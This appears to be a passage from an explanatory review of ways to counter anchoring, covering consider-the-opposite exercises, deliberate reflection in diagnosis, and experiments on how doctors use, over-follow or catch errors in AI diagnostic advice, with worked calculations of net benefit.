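The employee is imaginary and has no true rating, so even an unanchored average wouldn't be the right answer. Last year's score deserves some weight, though probably less than the 0.38 suggested by the financial firm's ratings. After giving two reasons, the British participants gave it a weight of about 0.25, which could be about right, too high or too low. A manager who ignored last year's score would have an anchoring index of zero but might be throwing away useful information.

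To test accuracy, researchers would need tasks with known answers and a group that sees no anchor. They would also need some anchors that are nearly right, because considering reasons against those could do the most harm. This matters more for AI advice, which is often nearly right, than for a number from a wheel of fortune.

### Mixed results with suppliers

A later experiment, *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, tested the same two-reason method on 406 people who assess suppliers for a living, with about six and a half years' experience on average. They first saw a company's scores from the previous year. The cost score was either 2 or 8, and the other scores were the same for everyone. They then rated the company from 1 to 9 on cost, quality, service and delivery, and said how likely they would be to use it again. They did not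 have to compare the company with the old score before rating it, which is closer to how firms work than the usual laboratory procedure.

The old cost score also affected ratings of other aspects. Participants who saw the 8 gave the company 6.2 for quality, compared with 5.4 among those who saw the 2, although the instructions said the four aspects were independent.

Giving two reasons why the old cost score was too high lowered the new cost rating from 6.21 to 5.75. Giving two reasons why it was too low raised the rating by less than 0.2 points. The gap between the ratings after high and low scores fell by roughly 40%, from about 1.6 points to 1. This reduction is similar to those in the British study but could be due to chance. The researchers reported the change after the high score as statistically significant, but they tested only for a change in the predicted direction. The more common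 test, which allows for a change either way, would put it just short of the conventional threshold. Giving reasons hardly changed the ratings of service and delivery after the high score.

The clearest benefit was in the decision about using the company again. Without reasons, participants put the chance of doing so at 73.5% after the high score and 60.1% after the low one. After giving reasons, they put it at 68.2% and 65.9%, which cut the gap from more than 13 points to about 2. The researchers tested each change separately and concluded that the method worked only against the high score, but the two changes were about the same size. A rough calculation from the published tests suggests that chance alone would reduce the gap this much only about 2% of the time.

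The same experiment tested a rival method based on scale distortion. Before seeing the old scores, some participants imagined the best possible supplier, deserving a 9 on everything, and the worst possible one, deserving a 1. This raised all four ratings after the low score and had no reliable effect after the high one. The researchers conclude that low and high anchors need different remedies. But ratings after the high score were also slightly higher with this method, so imagining the two extremes may have made people more generous in general. If so, the method would help a supplier with a poor history but would not lower an inflated rating.

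The timing of the request may explain why giving reasons had less effect on these ratings than on the British ones. The British participants had read about the employee's year, and the German mechanics had the car in front of them. The people rating the supplier seem to have been asked for reasons right after seeing the old scores, before reading about its recent performance, so they had almost no evidence to use in explaining why a score was wrong. A firm that wants managers to question last year's rating would probably do better to ask for reasons after they have reviewed this year's work.

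## Does considering alternatives help against an AI's wrong diagnosis?

A doctor who finds reasons against a diagnosis of pneumonia still has to work out what else the patient might have, whereas a manager who thinks a score of 80 is too high can just write a lower number. So in medicine, arguing against a diagnosis usually goes together with considering alternatives. Researchers have tested several ways of getting doctors to do both, mostly in studies that didn't involve AI.

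### Reflecting on a diagnosis without AI

The best-known method is deliberate reflection. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes how it works. The doctor reads the case, gives a first diagnosis, and then goes through these steps:

1. She lists the findings that support her diagnosis.
2. She lists the findings that speak against it.
3. She lists findings she would expect if the diagnosis were right, but which the patient doesn't have.
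4. She names other possible diagnoses and does the same for each.

The second step is much like consider-the-opposite, but the others go further. The breathless man's doctor would have to name an alternative, such as a clot, and ask what she would expect to find if he had it, which could lead her to check his legs for swelling. She also doesn't need to be told which way her first answer is wrong, unlike the people who had to explain why a rating of 91 was too high.

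Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, studied availability bias, the tendency to overrate a diagnosis because it comes to mind easily, in first- and second-year residents (doctors in specialist training). Second-year residents made errors consistent with this bias when they quickly diagnosed cases that resembled ones they had seen earlier. Reflecting on the cases afterwards tended to counter the bias and improved accuracy in both groups.

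Information from outside a case can mislead doctors even when nobody has proposed a diagnosis for the patient. This effect, called availability bias, is similar to anchoring on an AI's label but not quite the same. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read the Wikipedia entry on one of two diseases. Six hours later, in what seemed to be an unrelated study, they diagnosed eight cases. Their diagnostic accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.56 on cases that looked like the disease they had read about and 0.70 on cases that looked like the other one. An AI's label is a more direct suggestion, since it concerns the patient the doctor is examining.

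It is less clear why reflection helped. Mamede's residents reflected after making a quick diagnosis, so they also got a second look at the case. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* raises this doubt about similar work with residents, where the benefit may have come from extra time rather than less bias. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a group that looks at each case twice without following the reflection steps. Reflection also doesn't always work. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias*, a review, cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which seeing cases of dengue fever led residents to misdiagnose other cases, and reflection did not always correct these errors.

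### Why teaching doctors about bias didn't work

Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, tried to prevent such mistakes through training. During a four-week rotation in emergency medicine, they taught 145 medical students to apply mental checks against common biases. Another 46 students did the rotation without this training. At the end, both groups diagnosed cases on a computer. Some patients had a second illness that a student might miss after finding the first, some had only one illness, and some had an uncommon illness that looked like a common one.

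| Result | Trained students | Untrained students |
|---|---|---|
| Found the second illness | 54% | 48% |
| Reported a second illness that wasn't there | 64% | 77% |
| Identified the uncommon illness | 45% | 45% |

All of these differences could be due to chance. With only 46 untrained students, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but the result for uncommon illnesses doesn't suggest one. The training at least didn't make students diagnose illnesses too readily.

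The most important difference from Mamede's experiment is probably the timing of the help. The residents followed the steps while working on a case, whereas the students had to remember their training, recognise that a case called for it, and apply it without a prompt. A doctor who has stopped at "pneumonia" usually feels finished, so she has little reason to remember a lesson about stopping too early. Warnings about anchoring on numbers have also failed, perhaps for a similar reason.

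The two groups also differed in how much medicine they knew. Someone who doesn't know that a clot can cause a slight fever will gain little from comparing pneumonia with a clot. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* notes that reflection has helped residents and experienced physicians more than students. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, students reflected on each case, but it didn't help. But knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, reflection made students more accurate at diagnosing skin lesions.

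An experiment with 91 residents in Brazil suggests that knowing how to tell similar diseases apart can protect doctors against bias. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and de Faria, in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, had residents compare easily confused causes of either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea. The residents later saw a case of one disease and then a similar-looking case of another. Those who hadn't compared the relevant diseases were twice as likely to repeat the first diagnosis by mistake. A hospital worried about doctors anchoring on AI diagnoses might therefore do more good by teaching them to tell pneumonia from a clot than by teaching them about anchoring.

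### Has anyone tested arguing against an AI?

There seems to be no published trial in which people had to argue against an AI's diagnosis before giving their own. Researchers have instead tested related methods, in which the AI lists alternatives, explains its reasoning or comes with a signal of how far to trust it. None of these is a test of consider-the-opposite, because the person doesn't have to come up with reasons against the AI's diagnosis.

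*If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to answering this question. The researchers worked with ophthalmologists at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark, where an AI helps screen people with diabetes for damage to the retina, and designed a prototype in which the doctor examines the photographs and records a diagnosis before seeing the AI's result. If she finds something abnormal, she writes down her reasons and then sees the AI's result. If she finds nothing abnormal but the AI does, the software shows her what the AI found.

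Bach and colleagues call this last step "consider the opposite", but in it the AI challenges the doctor's answer. The breathless man's doctor would need to do almost the reverse and challenge the AI's answer. The step may help a tired doctor who has overlooked a small bleed in the eye, but it can't help her reject a false alarm, and if the AI is wrong, it may lead her to abandon a correct answer.

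An AI's disagreement can change people's minds. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), 81 people with little experience of AI symptom checkers chose a diagnosis and then heard an AI's recommendation. They changed their answer in 45.7% of trials when the AI disagreed and in 1.2% when it agreed. These changes may help or harm them, depending on how often the AI is right.

Six ophthalmologists reviewed the Danish prototype. Four thought "consider the opposite" would be the most helpful step for avoiding missed details. Three expected the prototype to make diagnoses more accurate, and the other three didn't think their own diagnoses could get any better, but nobody measured the prototype's effect on accuracy.

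### When the AI supplies the alternatives

If the aim is to make doctors consider other diagnoses, the simplest method would seem to be for the AI to list some. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 US radiologists, who had 13.6 years of medical experience on average. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real patients from a short description and one or two scans, which made 2,020 assessments in all. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4:

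- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a list of the five most likely diagnoses, with a short comment on each
- a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes as they were. The last two columns of the table show how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI, or the first one on its list. Where there is a range, the rate depended on whether the AI's explanation was sound.

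| Advice | AI's accuracy | Gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Matched the AI when it was right | Matched the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% for the first | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

The list of diagnoses did worst, although one might expect it to make doctors consider alternatives. Radiologists who saw it did little or no better than those without AI, and they gave the same wrong answer as the AI more than twice as often as radiologists who saw a single diagnosis.

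One patient, a 59-year-old woman, had a painful eye that had been blind for years, a mass behind it and more masses in her liver. The cause was a melanoma that had started inside the eye. GPT-4 listed "metastatic carcinoma" first, then four other conditions, none of them melanoma. The comments on the list explained why the first diagnosis fitted best and why each of the others was less likely. A radiologist reading them therefore got reasons against the alternatives but none against the AI's answer, which is nearly the reverse of the consider-the-opposite strategy. The step-by-step version started from the long-standing blindness and arrived at melanoma.

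Spitzer and colleagues suggest another explanation, based on research into how people judge whether a list of possible causes is complete. Five named diagnoses can look like all the possibilities, so the doctor stops thinking of others. Step-by-step reasoning supports only one diagnosis, but an experienced radiologist can check each step and may notice one that doesn't fit. But in the dermatology experiment by Xu, Hu and colleagues, lay people followed a wrong AI diagnosis more often when it came with a written explanation, perhaps because they couldn't tell which steps were wrong.

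The comparison also has a serious weakness. The AI was more accurate when it reasoned step by step, so radiologists in that group received better advice. The list's first diagnosis was wrong for seven patients and the step-by-step version was wrong for four, so the rates in the last column don't all concern the same mistakes. These rates also don't show how many radiologists would have made those mistakes without AI.

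Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this. When they adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right, step-by-step reasoning still did better than the list. But when they kept only the patients for whom the AI had been equally right or wrong in every format, that advantage disappeared. For these patients, radiologists were right 96% of the time with the list, 94% with step-by-step reasoning, 90% with a single diagnosis and 78% without AI. The percentages imply that only eight of the 20 patients were left, and the AI was probably right about all of them, since the group with the list could hardly have reached 96% otherwise. This check is therefore weak evidence about which format helps doctors catch an AI's mistakes.

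A shorter list might seem less exhaustive. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed lay people an AI's two most likely answers with a brief explanation of each. The questions ranged from general knowledge to spotting deception in conversations, and the researchers used this method only where the AI, GPT-5-mini, was least confident. On the 122 questions in the final test, people were right 28.4% of the time alone and 38.3% with the two answers. The AI alone scored 37.7%.

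Seeing the two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI's own answer was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues conclude that people mostly benefited by adopting correct suggestions rather than by catching wrong ones. They also report that people anchored on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when it was correct.

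Still, a wrong first suggestion didn't make people less accurate on average, whereas wrong advice did make clinicians less accurate in many experiments. The second answer may have protected people somewhat, or they may have had few correct answers to lose, since they were right only about a quarter of the time. The experiment had no group that saw only the AI's top answer, which would have helped to decide between these explanations.

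### Telling doctors when to doubt the AI

Another approach is to tell doctors which of the AI's answers need checking. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, after their earlier trial had shown that trained physicians follow a chatbot's mistakes. This time, 72 physicians, all trained in AI, diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the vignettes.

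About half of the physicians, chosen at random, also saw two cues, which the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva describes. At the top of the panel was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. Next to each recommendation was a coloured signal based on how confident three AI models were, on average, that it was right:

- Red meant that their confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
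- Orange meant that it was above that level but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three were completely confident.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), according to graders who didn't know which group each physician was in. This gain is about half the drop in scores that flawed advice caused in the earlier trial, though that trial used a different version of ChatGPT and different physicians.

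This trial is the best direct evidence that a simple change to the screen can improve how physicians use a fallible AI. Like the confidence labels in the experiments by Rastogi and colleagues, the signals gave physicians better information about how much to trust the AI. They gave no reasons against a recommendation and no other diagnosis, so the trial isn't evidence that considering alternatives works. The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial also can't show which one mattered. Nor does a higher average score show how many correct recommendations the physicians rejected because of a red or orange light.

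The planted errors probably made the signals look more reliable than they would be in a hospital. ChatGPT-5.1 hadn't made these errors, so GPT-5.1, one of the three models rating the altered advice, had a good chance of spotting them. When an AI makes a mistake of its own, it may be just as confident as usual, and the other two models may share the mistake if they were trained on similar texts. A green light would then reassure the physician about a wrong diagnosis.

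People may also catch more of an AI's mistakes if they have a reason to try. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), paying people for correct answers made them more accurate when AI advice was available, but not when they worked alone. The researchers think the money made people more willing to override the advice. Doctors already have strong reasons to be right, so the result may not apply to them.

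### Losing right answers

Any exercise that makes doctors doubt an AI will sometimes make them doubt a correct diagnosis. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* calls it "backfiring" when someone abandons a correct first diagnosis after reflecting. Even if this is rare, the harm can outweigh the benefit, because a good AI is right much more often than it is wrong.

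Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a doctor who simply accepts its answers gets the same 90 right. She then starts listing reasons against every label. This rescues 4 of the 10 cases the AI got wrong, but it also leads her to give up 3% of the 90 correct diagnoses. The overall effect is

net gain = (wrong cases × share rescued) − (right cases × share lost)

= 10 × 0.4 − 90 × 0.03 = 4 − 2.7 = +1.3 cases.

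If she gives up 6% of the correct diagnoses instead, the result is

10 × 0.4 − 90 × 0.06 = 4 − 5.4 = −1.4 cases.

A difference of three percentage points is enough to make a useful exercise harmful. The gains and losses cancel out when she loses 4 of the 90 correct diagnoses, or about 4.4%. An experiment that included only the AI's mistakes would show the same 40% rescue rate in both examples and none of the harm.

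The balance also depends on how accurate the AI is. If it is right in 80 of 100 cases, even the doctor who gives up 6% of correct diagnoses gets 3.2 more cases right than if she had accepted every label (20 × 0.4 − 80 × 0.06 = 3.2). If it is right in 95, the doctor who gives up only 3% gets 0.85 fewer right (5 × 0.4 − 95 × 0.03 = −0.85). So an exercise that helps now could do harm after a software update makes the AI more accurate, unless doctors also get better at telling which labels to reject. As with the order of answers, it also matters which mistakes do the most harm.

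A hospital could get better results by using the exercise only where the AI is likely to be wrong. Suppose the doctor argues against the AI's diagnosis only in the 20 cases where the AI is least confident, and these include 7 of its 10 mistakes. Even at the 6% loss rate, she gains 7 × 0.4 − 13 × 0.06, or about 2 cases, and does a fifth of the work.

This depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. In tests by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, GPT-5-mini was often about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, and on the deception questions its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If confidence were no better than chance in the example, the 20 cases would contain only about 2 of the 10 mistakes, and the doctor would lose slightly more than she gained (2 × 0.4 − 18 × 0.06 = −0.28).

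### Do doctors have the time?

Listing reasons also takes time. If it takes a minute per patient, the doctor in the first example spends 100 minutes to get 1.3 more diagnoses right, or about 77 minutes for each.

The ophthalmologists in Denmark were very conscious of time pressure. According to Bach and colleagues, the country had 383 ophthalmologists for almost 700,000 patients in 2018, or about 1,800 patients each. The AI at their hospital marks each photograph green, yellow or red, depending on how many signs of damage it finds. When every photograph was green, doctors spent about 5 seconds on each instead of the usual 15, which saves 100 seconds for a patient with ten photographs. Saving time was one of the main reasons the hospital bought the system, and hiding the colours until the doctor has made her own diagnosis would remove most of that saving.

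The speed is also risky because the AI checks for only two signs of diabetic eye disease. One doctor recalled that the AI had marked a photograph green even though it showed a large tumour.

The doctors most disliked having to write down their reasons. One said "no thanks" to it, citing efficiency, and others pointed out that they already describe their findings in the patient's record. Another thought the whole procedure would be ideal if she had unlimited time. Some also objected to having their work checked by software they didn't think much of, and one compared it to a janitor lecturing an executive. All six thought the steps would be useful for training less experienced colleagues.

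These are the views of six people at one hospital about a prototype they had just seen, and doctors may feel differently about a step that takes ten seconds or one that has just saved them from a serious mistake. But even a method that works well in an experiment won't help if doctors skip it. Bach and colleagues recommend turning such steps on occasionally instead of for every patient.

When Mamede's experiment appeared in 2010, Stephen Pauker and John Wong raised the same problem in an editorial quoted by Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010). They wrote that reflection has to be selective to be practical, and that nobody had shown how to tell when it is needed. One possible answer is for the doctor to record her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, then go through the steps only if the two differ, listing reasons against both diagnoses. This would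 take little time if the AI usually agreed with her, but it would never prompt her to reconsider when she and the AI had made the same mistake.
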